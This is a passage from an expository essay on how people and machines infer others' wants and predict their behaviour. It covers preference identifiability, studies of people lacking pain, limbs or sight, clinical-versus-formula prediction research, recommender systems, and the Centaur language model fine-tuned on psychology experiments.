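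Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the silly ones. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. An explanation that divides a person into desires and a way of pursuing them has to reproduce the person's policy, because running the second part on the first yields what the person does. So it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The silly explanations are hardly longer than that program, since each consists of the policy plus a few lines such as "and the agent wants to do exactly this". The true explanation, which describes the person's desires and failings separately, has no advantage over them and may well be longer. Reversing any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and acts to thwart those desires, also adds only a few lines.

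This is a strong result about desires, but it doesn't show that behavior is hard to predict. All the rival explanations fit the same policy, so they give the same prediction of what the person will do next. The ambiguity affects prediction only when an observer has seen part of the policy and has to guess the rest. An observer who thinks the man likes tea and one who thinks he reaches for the nearest pot will predict different things if someone moves the pot. Watching him can then show which observer is wrong, but no further observation can correct a mistake about whether he is glad to have the tea.

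### How much ambiguity remains under an assumption

Most later work on this problem assumes something about how people choose, and can then often infer quite a lot from their choices. If people choose noisily, in the way Baker and colleagues assume, then how often they choose something reflects how much they prefer it. Someone who picks tea over another drink 90 percent of the time must prefer tea, and the size of that preference multiplied by beta, which measures how reliably they choose what they prefer, is about 2.2. Choices between the two drinks can't separate these numbers, because a careless chooser with a strong preference can produce the same record as a careful chooser with a mild one.

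Mathematicians call this partial identifiability, which means that the evidence narrows the possibilities to a known family but doesn't single out one member. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that an agent's goals can be recovered almost completely by observing it in sufficiently different environments, provided the observer knows how the noise in its choices works. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2023) worked out which ambiguities remain for several kinds of evidence and whether they matter for different uses of the answer. An ambiguity is harmless if every remaining possibility leads to the same action. For example, someone choosing a drink for the man above doesn't need to know how strong his preference is, but someone deciding whether he or his coffee-loving wife should get the last cup does.

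Inferring goals from behavior depends on an assumption about how people choose, and a wrong assumption can mislead. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes experiments in which people watched an agent try to collect one of several gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one maze, the agent needed to collect two more keys before heading for a red gem. Instead, it used a key on the first door and got stuck at the second. People recognized that it wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. At that point, a program that modeled the agent as a near-perfect planner with some random slips lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow gem, which the agent could still reach. In another task, an agent stacking lettered blocks spelled "paer". People took it for a misspelling of "pear",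 while the same kind of program rated "reap" more likely because fewer moves would produce it.

A program that allowed for confused goals, short-sighted plans and clumsy actions matched people's judgments better overall than simpler versions did, although the simpler versions did slightly better on some kinds of mistake. People seem to use a fairly detailed theory of human error, or a mind that makes the same errors. The researchers gave their program its list of errors, so the experiments don't show how an outsider would get such a list.

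### An alien who gets people wrong

Armstrong argues that people avoid the ambiguity because they already share a theory of mind. They largely agree about who wants what and who has made a mistake, and this agreement supplies assumptions that they could not get from behavior alone. He suggests that a being without this shared theory might be unable to learn it.

He imagines an alien who studies humans carefully. She notices that people say different things when they are emotional and in public than when they are calm and in private. Among her own kind, emotional public speech is the sincere kind, so she assumes the same is true of humans. Much of the evidence seems to fit. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and they treat the powerful with deference, as she would expect if the praise were sincere. If a friend calmly explains her mistake in private, she politely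 agrees but disregards it, because she assumes calm private statements are insincere. If the friend makes a scene about it in public, he sounds unnatural, and other people are shouting the opposite.

The story shows how a wrong starting assumption can lead someone to dismiss the evidence against it, but the alien seems to give up too easily. She could find facts that people have a motive to lie about, such as whether someone took money from the till, and check which kind of statement is more often true. This wouldn't strictly prove which kind reveals what people want, but she would need an odd reason to trust the more reliable kind about everything except that. A careful researcher would also be less sure of her theory and notice that some people blurt out in anger what they normally hide. The story makes a stronger case that an alien might take a very long time to learn about us than that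 she never could.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does support the stronger claim that observation alone can never establish a person's preferences. Armstrong extends this even to a perfect simulation of someone's brain. He holds that preferences are an interpretation of the brain, not a fact about it, so even a complete description of the brain doesn't contain them. He rejects the objection that the information must be in the brain because people know what they want. In his view, most interpretations are stupid, but an observer can't find out which ones by observing more. He does think that an observer with access to the brain would probably need less help than one that had only behavior, though someone would still have to tell it what certain parts do, for instance that one of them is a pleasure center.

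### What an outsider would need

An outsider that has seen enough behavior in enough situations can forecast behavior without answering any of these questions. To say what people want, it needs assumptions that connect wants to the evidence. It might assume that people mostly try to get what they want and are usually sincere when they calmly tell a friend what that is. It would also need to know how people usually fail, such as by forgetting their keys, and have some idea of which few goals are worth considering, because otherwise there would be too many to search through.

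Armstrong says it is unclear whether a few simple assumptions would be enough or whether the outsider would need many subtle ones. The outsider could get them by sharing our drives, as some researchers propose for machines, or from human judgments about what someone wanted or got wrong in particular cases. Someone who sees the blocks and hears "she meant to spell pear" learns something the blocks alone could not show. Ordinary writing contains an enormous number of these judgments, because novelists, judges and gossips explain what people wanted and where they went wrong. People also rely on such judgments to understand experiences they have never had.

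## People who understand experiences they have never had

Someone who has never felt pain can still know that a dentist's drill hurts, and can often say roughly how much. Such people give researchers a way to test simulation theory, which holds that we understand another person's state by reusing the machinery that produces that state in ourselves. If the theory is right, people whose machinery is missing or damaged should have trouble recognizing the state in others. If they do as well as everyone else on some task, the task doesn't require that kind of simulation, as *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains. Failure is harder to interpret, because whatever damaged the machinery may have damaged other things too.

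### Fear and disgust

In 2005, Goldman and the philosopher Chandra Sripada collected evidence of what they called paired deficits, in which a person loses both the normal experience of an emotion and the ability to recognize it in faces. A patient known as S.M. had lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, to a rare disease. She seemed to feel almost no fear and was very bad at recognizing it in faces, although she could recognize most other expressions. Another patient, N.K., had damage to his insula, a fold of the brain's outer layer, and to some nearby structures. He felt less disgust than most people and had particular trouble recognizing it in others.

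A simulation theorist can explain both cases the same way. Seeing a frightened face normally produces a faint version of the same fear in the observer, who identifies it and attributes it to the other person. An observer who can't feel fear has nothing to identify. If people recognize expressions by applying knowledge about faces, it isn't obvious why someone who stops feeling fear should forget what it looks like. A theory-theorist could reply that the damaged area also stores that knowledge, but would have to assume this separately for each emotion.

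Ralph Adolphs and colleagues offered a different explanation of S.M.'s case in the same year. They found that she didn't look at people's eyes, which show fear more clearly than the rest of the face. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally, but she stopped looking at them once the reminders ended. Her amygdalae were still missing, so her difficulty had come from not getting the information that amygdalae normally lead people to look for. N.K.'s case is harder to explain this way, because he also had trouble recognizing disgust in people's voices.

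Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that gradually destroys parts of the brain, provides mixed evidence. The philosopher Luca Barlassina argued in 2013 that people with the disease recognize disgust poorly in faces but can still recognize it from other cues. A patient might misread a grimace but still know how someone will feel about finding a maggot in a sandwich. Barlassina favors a hybrid account, and the pattern suggests that people have more than one way of telling that someone is disgusted. But the disease affects thinking broadly, so a patient's trouble with faces might have little to do with his own feelings.

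Some simulation theorists have suggested that people recognize an expression by copying it slightly with their own faces and noticing how that feels. People who cannot move their faces can't do this. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) report in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* that some people born with facial paralysis do as well as anyone else on difficult tests of lip-reading and of recognizing expressions. So copying doesn't seem to be necessary, though a person might still reproduce the emotion without moving her face.

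### People who can't feel pain

A few people are born with an inherited condition in which the nerves that normally carry pain signals don't work. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether such people could judge the pain of others. Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, gives more detail about the methods. There were twelve patients, and none of them grimaced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, or touched their skin with something at 50 degrees Celsius. The patients and a larger comparison group took three tests:

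- They read about situations such as getting a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and rated how much each would hurt on a scale from 1 to 10. The patients' ratings of other people's pain were much the same as the comparison group's.
- They judged from people's facial expressions whether they were in pain. Here too the patients did much the same as the others.
- They watched clips of accidents, such as a boxer badly twisting his ankle and a gymnast falling from a high bar, and rated the victim's pain. The clips didn't show the victims' faces or let viewers hear them cry out. The patients gave lower ratings on average, differed more from one another, and found the clips less upsetting.

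The patients did worse on the only test that gave them neither a description nor a face to go by. Someone who can't feel pain has probably heard dozens of people complain about the dentist, but he is much less likely to have heard how it feels to fall forward on a treadmill. Most viewers wince at such a fall, while he has to estimate how much it hurts.

Among the patients, those who scored higher on a general empathy questionnaire also gave higher ratings of pain. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who can't feel pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they have enough empathy to compensate. With only twelve patients, this correlation could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that the patients had to work out what most people notice automatically. Paul, a man with no sense of pain, similarly says in *The Stuff of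 Superheroes*, an extract from a book published by Macmillan, that he finds it hard to show empathy to people in pain because it is hard to understand something he doesn't feel.

Danziger and other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 healthy people while they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that two regions associated with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. Danziger told Science News, for *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, that his team had expected a huge difference and saw the opposite. The groups did differ in smaller ways. Healthy people whose brains responded more strongly also showed more bodily arousal, which wasn't true of the patients. The patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in regions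 near the middle of the brain that people use to take someone else's perspective. The team couldn't measure the amygdala, so they could not rule out that the amygdala mirrors pain in people who feel it.

Danziger's team argued that activity in the insula and cingulate cortex reflects how upsetting the scene is rather than copying the victim's pain. A later experiment by Tim Salomons and colleagues fits this interpretation. Health Imaging reported that they applied normally painful stimuli to the hands of two people who can't feel pain and four people who can. The four rated the pain at about 3 out of 10 and the two felt none, but the supposed pain regions responded normally in all six.

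These patients are a weaker counterexample to simulation theory than they first appear. They lack a signal from the skin, but as Neurocritic points out, the fault is in their nerves, not their brains, so they still have the parts of the brain that react to something bad happening. Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* reports that patients with damage only to the front part of the insula, one of those parts, had more trouble judging how people in pain felt than healthy people or patients with damage to the cingulate cortex. So judging someone's pain may depend on being able to find things unpleasant, even if it doesn't depend on having felt pain.

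Experimenters have also temporarily reduced pain in people who can feel it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that hypnosis that dulled people's own pain also weakened their brain responses to other people's pain. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy* describes a preregistered study in which researchers put a placebo gel on the right hands of 45 people, who then felt less pain in that hand than in the other. The researchers expected them to feel less empathy for people with injured right hands, but found no such effect in their ratings or brain activity. Hypnosis may blunt people's reactions to unpleasant things in general, which a gel on one hand would not do.

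### Watching arms without having any

Mirror neurons, which neuroscientists discovered in monkeys, fire when a monkey performs an action and also when it watches someone else perform it. Some researchers concluded that people understand actions by covertly imitating them, so that an observer recognizes a wave because her own brain prepares to wave. Someone born without arms has never waved, and the part of the brain that would have controlled the arms usually controls neighboring parts of the body instead.

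Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2015), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, rejected the theory that people understand others' actions by internally imitating them. *Motor simulation does not underlie action perception*, a conference abstract on the same question, reports eight experiments in which five people born without upper limbs could perceive, predict, understand and remember arm movements, contrary to the theory's prediction.

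Vannuscorps and Caramazza have since qualified their view. In one experiment, they gradually revealed videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar, to find out how much people needed to see. The five did as well as the comparison group. In another experiment, the videos showed only a few moving dots at the actor's main joints. Compared with other people, three of the five recognized fewer arm actions than leg actions, while two did slightly better with arms. The researchers took those two as proof that vision alone is enough even for very poor images. They later noticed that about 30 percent of ordinary people had a bigger advantage for arm actions than these two, who might therefore still have been at some disadvantage.

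In 2023, Vannuscorps and Caramazza added three more people without arms to their study and compared all eight with 27 people who had arms. The eight recognized mimed arm actions as efficiently as the others, but when actions were shown as moving dots, they were worse as a group at recognizing arm actions than leg actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people usually recognize an action by matching what they see to a stored description of it, and use imitation when that fails. Covertly copying a puzzling movement could help people keep it in mind longer. It could also help them recognize it as a movement they make themselves, much as some people who can no longer read can identify a letter by tracing it.

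Some of the eight lacked less of the relevant machinery than others. One had normal hands attached a few centimeters below the shoulders, and another had short arms with some fingers. All of them except one woman, who was also born without legs, might have imagined playing the guitar with their feet. Brain scans show that people born without arms use the regions that control their feet and mouths when they watch hand actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that this can't explain how they recognize the action, because viewers have to know that an actress is playing the guitar before they can work out how to do it with their own feet. Their reply seems right if the feet need quite different movements, but it is less clear for simple actions such as pushing.

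### Knowing about sight without seeing

People who are blind from birth can't learn about others by watching their faces, and they have never experienced seeing. The review *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* treats watching faces and the experience of seeing as possible building blocks of mindreading. But blind people use words like "see" and "look" sensibly from early childhood. In a 1985 book, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl called Kelli, who knew that other people could see things from a distance and that she had to hold up an object for them to see it. When someone told her to look at something, she explored it with her hands.

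In 2009, Marina Bedny and colleagues scanned the brains of adults who were blind from birth while they listened to stories about what other people believed. Some characters had formed their beliefs by seeing something and others by hearing it. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* reports that blind and sighted people used the same brain regions to think about minds. If people had to use their own visual processes to think about what someone saw, we would expect the two groups to differ, at least for the stories about seeing. But activity in the same regions doesn't show that both groups did the same thing there or did it equally well. The same paper notes that nobody yet knew whether blind people get enough information during ordinary conversation to follow other people's thoughts as successfully as sighted people do.

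Tests of blind children have given mixed results. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, gave false-belief tests to 60 sighted, 33 legally blind and 23 totally blind children aged 7 to 10. The totally blind children scored lower than the sighted children, and the legally blind children were in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay with suitable verbal tests, but many of the children were older, so the researchers could have missed an early delay that the children later made up. The researchers suggest that blind children rely more on language to learn what sighted children can partly learn by watching.

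These tests are mostly about belief, so a blind child who fails one has failed to understand something she experiences herself. That would be odd if mindreading depended only on having had the same kind of state. She lacks much of the usual evidence about other people's beliefs, and the delay suggests that this evidence matters. Blindness caused by brain damage makes the comparison harder, and some studies have found delays only in children with this kind of blindness.

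### Passing on a story

Autism is a more general difference than the lack of pain, arms or sight, because it affects how a person thinks and communicates. Researchers often assumed that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people were the autistic person's fault. In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton proposed that both people have trouble understanding a mind unlike their own, and called this the double empathy problem. If he is right, autistic people should understand one another well.

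In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues used a version of the children's game Telephone to test how well autistic and non-autistic adults pass information to each other. A researcher read a strange story about a bear, containing 30 details, to the first of eight people, who told it to the second, and so on. The 72 adults formed nine chains, three with only autistic people, three with only non-autistic people, and three in which the two alternated. On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains and 12.4 in the non-autistic chains, but only 8.9 in the mixed chains. People in the mixed chains also tended to report less rapport with their partners.

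Crompton and colleagues wrote that the mixed chains lost details faster, but in their regression most of the difference was present from the first telling. The first person in a mixed chain passed on about 14 details, compared with 20 in a non-autistic chain, and by the eighth person the gap had shrunk to one or two. The first telling in the mixed chains depended on just three people, all non-autistic. The researchers suggest that they may have been anxious about talking to an autistic listener or may have simplified the story. The mixed chains still did somewhat worse when the researchers measured each person against the first teller in the chain, but three chains of each kind is a small sample for a general conclusion.

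The result about mixed chains did not replicate. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six. The hypotheses and methods were preregistered, and the chains passed on both a made-up story and a factual passage. Mixed chains passed on about as much as the others. The data favored a model that left out the type of chain by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic and non-autistic chains again did not differ overall, although the autistic chains lost details from the story slightly faster. The rapport results differed from before, with tellers in non-autistic chains reporting more rapport than tellers in autistic or mixed chains.

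The researchers suggest that the larger study included a more varied group of people, and that differences in age, gender and ethnicity may have hidden the effect of autism. The autistic participants were also younger and may have worked harder to seem non-autistic. Either could be true, but the simplest explanation is that the original difference was partly due to chance. In any case, remembering a story about a bear takes little insight into the person telling it. Other studies, mostly small ones, come closer to testing mindreading. The 2025 paper cites experiments in which autistic observers were better at predicting autistic people's movements, and non-autistic observers were better at predicting non-autistic people's. Those results suggest that likeness helps, though people also tend to have more practice with people like themselves, which could also explain the results.

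### What everyone in these studies still shares

Each of these people lacks one common human capacity but has nearly all the others. The patients who can't feel pain have presumably been sad, embarrassed and afraid, and Jarrett reports a suggestion that they use their experience of grief or rejection to understand physical pain. A blind person knows from hearing what it is like to perceive something at a distance. So a simulation theorist can say that these people are still simulating, using the most similar state they have experienced. This would explain why their judgments are fairly good but sometimes wrong.

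People also learn about experiences they have never had from what others tell them. *Pain suffering and the self* cites work suggesting that someone who lacks a body part understands pain in it by inference, without an emotional response that mirrors the pain. Theory-theorists say everyone understands other people in roughly this way. The best evidence that information can replace experience is the pain questionnaire, in which twelve people who had never felt a toothache or a bite rated them much as everyone else did. They almost certainly learned to do this from others. But testimony may help them only because they can already understand much of it. A child who can't feel pain can understand that burns hurt because she knows what it is to hate something. None of these experiments separates the effect of testimony from that of the feelings that help people understand it.

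The experiments refute the strong claim that nobody can understand a state without having been in it. Anyone who says that a machine can't understand pain because it has never felt any needs a better argument, since the twelve patients have never felt any either. But the patients' results don't show that a machine that had never felt anything would do as well as they did. Even if a person can do without any one part of the machinery, a predictor may not be able to do without all of it.

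Their mistakes suggest where such a machine might go wrong. The patients misjudged accidents that they could only watch, and the people without arms had trouble with actions they could see only as moving dots. Both groups did well when the case was familiar or someone had described it. A machine that had read far more descriptions of pain than any patient has heard might still misjudge an injury that nobody had described. But it might also find patterns in those descriptions that no patient could, so the patients' failures don't prove that it would fail too.

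Every living person has some human cognitive machinery, so testing a predictor that has none requires building one. Psychologists began doing this long before language models, with formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

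## Simple formulas compared with human judges

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners would do well on parole. He listed 21 factors, such as a prisoner's age and number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were in the prisoner's favor. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compares this count with the judgments of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were slightly better at identifying the men who would succeed but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

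In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. A clinician can think a case over, perhaps with colleagues, or someone can put the same facts into an equation. Researchers have repeated the comparison many times. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of studies on human health and behavior. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, although clinicians should have had a large advantage if predicting people required a human-like mind. The formulas did substantially better than clinicians in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 percent.

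Clinicians' performance relative to formulas was worse when the information included an interview. This is a problem for the view that being similar to the person judged helps, because an interview lets a clinician respond to a patient as one person to another. Dawes reports in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas with poorly chosen weights do better than clinical intuition when both the evidence and the outcome are numbers.

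### A formula made from a psychologist

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula could judge more accurately than the person it imitates. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had looked at 11 scores from a personality questionnaire for each of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, the patient seemed. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed the patients, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

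For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then rated the patients again using only the weights. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's at 0.31. The gap is small, but the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it came from in 25 of the 29 cases. When Goldberg built the formulas from a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still beat 23 of the 29 psychologists.

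A formula applies the same weights every time, while a tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on Monday and Tuesday. Goldberg makes the comparison exact with an equation, which in words is roughly:

judge's accuracy = (formula's accuracy × how closely the judge follows the formula) + useful judgment outside the formula

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with his own formula's at 0.77. If his departures from the formula had been random, his accuracy would have been 0.31 times 0.77, or 0.24, which is 0.07 below the formula's. His actual accuracy was about 0.28 because he also noticed things the formula missed. Many psychologists believed that this questionnaire's scores had to be read together as a pattern, which is partly why Meehl chose it. Reading patterns apparently improved their accuracy, but by less than their inconsistency reduced it.

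| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Formula adding three scores and subtracting two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Typical formula based on one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments worked better than imitating one psychologist, and a formula based on the average did no better than the average itself. This fits Goldberg's explanation, because averaging already cancels most of the random variation in the judgments.

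The experiment is a poor test of whether simulation helps people understand patients. Nobody can imagine being a person with 11 particular scores, so the psychologists were presumably applying what they had learned about the questionnaire. The experiment is better evidence about how to predict the psychologists. Goldberg writes that for many kinds of clinical decision, a simple formula predicts a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's own repeat ratings of the same cases would. Hardly anyone supposes that the judge multiplies scores by weights in his head. The formula predicts his ratings without reproducing how he reaches them, and on this task it does nearly as well as any predictor could.

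### Jokes and films

Simulation has a much better chance of predicting whether a friend will laugh at a joke, because the person predicting can hear the joke and notice whether it is funny. Michael Yeomans and colleagues tested this in 2019 and found that recommender software predicted which jokes a person would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *You Know What You Will Like*. Such software needs no sense of humor. If people who enjoyed the same jokes as Ruth also tended to enjoy another one, it predicts that she will enjoy that one too.

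In a 2008 experiment, members of MovieLens, a website for rating films, saw some of a stranger's ratings and predicted other ratings by the same person. The site's software was more accurate on average, though some members beat it. According to *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing* (2014), people's predictions got worse as the stranger's profile became more like their own. Simulation theorists would expect the opposite. Perhaps people relied more on their own taste when a stranger seemed similar, but the stranger wasn't similar enough for that to work, though this is a guess about a single result.

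Chen and colleagues divide a person's rating of a film into four parts: how much people in general like the film, how generously the person rates films, how well the film suits her, and chance circumstances on the evening she watches it. Software with many ratings can estimate the first two very precisely. A friend who concentrates on whether the film would suit Ruth may have only a rough idea of how much other people liked it.

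People do much better when they predict themselves. In 2023 and 2024, MovieLens asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues found 551 cases, from 277 members, in which the member rated the film at least a day later. The expectations correlated with the ratings at 0.69, compared with 0.34 for the website's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. Adding the member's expectation to the data the software already had reduced the average squared error by 26 percent. But when predicting which of two films a member would rate higher, the trained recommenders were correct 64 to 67 percent of the time and the members 72 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better.

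A member predicting her own rating has the right machinery, since it is her own. She also knows things the website doesn't, for example that she loves the director's earlier work but never rated it, or that the trailer didn't impress her. Chen and colleagues attribute her advantage to such information, but their data can't separate its effect from that of being the same person. Having the right machinery doesn't always help much. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, people predicted their own reaction to an event better when they knew how a stranger had reacted to it than when they had information about the event itself.

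Recommender software also relies on strangers' reports, in enormous numbers. It has no sense of humor, and it can predict who will find a joke funny only after other people have rated that joke. The joke study is therefore good evidence that a predictor needn't share human reactions, but not that it could do without any record of them.

### Personality from Facebook likes

In 2015, Wu Youyou and colleagues compared personality judgments made by computer models with those made by friends and relatives. The models were built from the pages people had "liked" on Facebook, such as those about bands or hobbies. According to Chen and colleagues, the models were more accurate than friends, family and spouses.

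The models are again weighted sums. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused the predictions, explains that Youyou and colleagues used a form of regression that gives many likes no weight. They divided people into ten groups and predicted each group using weights fitted on the other nine, so each person's prediction came from weights fitted on other people. The personality scores came from a standard questionnaire covering five traits, such as extraversion.

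Software can judge personality more accurately than a spouse and still not be very accurate. In an earlier study of over 58,000 Facebook users by Michal Kosinski and colleagues, likes predicted the five traits with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43. *Toward Psychoinformatics* notes that a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation. Measuring accuracy against a questionnaire also favors the software, which learned from many people's answers to it. A man who has never seen anyone else's answers may not know where his wife would fall on the questionnaire's scale, though he may know very well that she would never ask a neighbor for a favor.

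### Errors that lean one way

Goldberg's psychologists lost accuracy partly through random error, which tired people would make even with a perfect method of simulation. Errors that always go in the same direction are harder for simulation theorists to explain. Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, illustrates the difference with an inner tube sliding down a spiral waterslide that ends a foot above the pool. Many people asked where the tube will land draw a path that keeps curving, though the tube would fly off straight. Someone who slid a miniature tube down a scale model would also make errors, but those errors would scatter around the right answer. People who draw the same wrong curve must be using a mistaken theory of motion.

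Saxe argues that if people predicted one another by running their own minds, they would be like the person with the scale model. In an experiment by Ted Ruffman, a child and an adult saw a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow beads. Someone moved a bead from the round dish into a bag under cover, and only the child knew it was green. When asked what color the adult thought it was, four-year-olds overwhelmingly said red. None said yellow, so they weren't guessing at random. They seem to have believed that anyone who doesn't know something must get it wrong.

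Adults make errors of this kind too. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they themselves were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People took about as much credit for the bad events as for the good ones, but they predicted that their spouse would claim more of the good and less of the bad. Students who didn't know the couples expected this even more strongly. Spouses would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their partner would answer much as they did, but a cynical theory apparently kept them from using their own minds as a guide.

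Simulation theorists usually reply that the simulation process was sound but the observer gave it the wrong inputs. This explains some errors well. People who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it, perhaps because they fail to set their own knowledge aside. It could also explain why people underestimated how attached they would become to a mug, since imagining owning a mug may be a poor substitute for owning one.

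A failure to set aside one's own knowledge doesn't explain the beads. A child who failed to do so would say that the adult thinks the bead is green, and a child who succeeded would say that the adult doesn't know. Saxe asks why the inputs should go wrong in just the way that produces "red". One could answer that a person's beliefs about minds help to choose the inputs, but that hybrid theory gives up the claim that people need no theory of minds. Her objection seems decisive against the purest form of simulation theory, but much weaker against philosophers who already thought that people use both methods.

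Stich and Nichols, who first used the argument from error, later drew a more limited conclusion. They observed that people are bad at predicting biased decisions but good at predicting the conclusions others will draw from evidence, and suggested that people probably simulate where they are accurate and use another method where they aren't. Saxe disagrees because a rough theory can also be right most of the time, and people keep their mental shortcuts because those shortcuts usually work.

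Outside predictors need not make the same mistakes as people. A formula fitted to what couples said about their marriages would not predict that spouses are self-serving, because the data don't show it. Goldberg's formulas, by contrast, were fitted to psychologists' ratings, so they also reproduce the psychologists' misconceptions.

### What people supplied

The formulas in these studies depended on a good deal of earlier human work. Burgess relied on expert opinion about which factors were favorable. Psychologists wrote the questions behind Goldberg's 11 scores, and patients answered them by consulting their own thoughts and feelings. Goldberg would have people discover new evidence worth measuring and leave the formula to combine it. The studies therefore show that people are poor at combining evidence consistently, which is a much narrower failing than being poor at understanding one another.

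The formulas predicted narrow outcomes, such as whether a man succeeded on parole or how many stars a film got, and the same question came up hundreds or thousands of times. Most of the formulas were built from past data on the outcome they predicted. Goldberg's models of judges are a partial exception, since they needed no diagnoses, but they needed about a hundred of each judge's ratings. Burgess's count could indicate whether a man was likely to break his parole, but not what he would do if his brother asked him to hide a stolen car. A psychiatrist who had talked to him could at least make a sensible guess about that.

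Within those limits, the formulas are strong evidence against the claim that predicting behavior takes a human kind of process. They provide hardly any evidence about following someone's thoughts, the subject of Heal's argument. Nobody has records of what thousands of people concluded when the ferry stopped running the day before a wedding, so there is no data to fit a formula to. To predict Ruth with a formula, someone would also have to decide which facts about her to turn into numbers, which is the problem of relevance again. A language model can take in her story as ordinary text, so nobody has to make that choice for it.

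## Language models that predict people

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. During training, a program compares the model's predictions for a passage with the tokens that came next, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to make those tokens slightly more probable. What comes next in a novel or an online argument often depends on what people think and want, so a model that had learned nothing about people would predict such texts badly.

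Researchers have two main ways to make a language model predict what a particular person will do. They can write a prompt that describes the person and the situation and ask the model what the person will do, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Or they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on records of human choices so that it gives higher probabilities to the choices people make.

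### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then among the strongest freely available models, to predict what people do in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. *Nature* published the final version of the paper in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The training data, a collection called Psych-101, covers 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, all rewritten by hand as plain text. Each record covers one participant's whole session in order, including the instructions, the choices and any feedback. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines and see how many points they get. In another, they choose between an 80 percent chance of four points and a guaranteed three. In others, they remember letters or pick the odd one out of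 a tablet, a fox and a vent.

Binz and colleagues kept Llama's parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number. They trained the new parameters only to predict the words that recorded a participant's response, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the wording of instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. Longer training made the model overfit, meaning it fitted the training records too closely and did worse on new ones.

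The researchers scored Centaur by the probability it gave each human response, then averaged the scores over all responses. Lower scores are better. If a participant pressed B and the model had given B a probability of 60 percent, the score for that response is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. A probability of 90 percent would have scored 0.11, and 10 percent would have scored 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

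| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The top row reports a held-out test, which uses people or items that the researchers kept out of training but that come from the same kind of situation. Here they trained on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically gave the participant's response a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models. The specialized models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular tasks, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains,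 losses and risks. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

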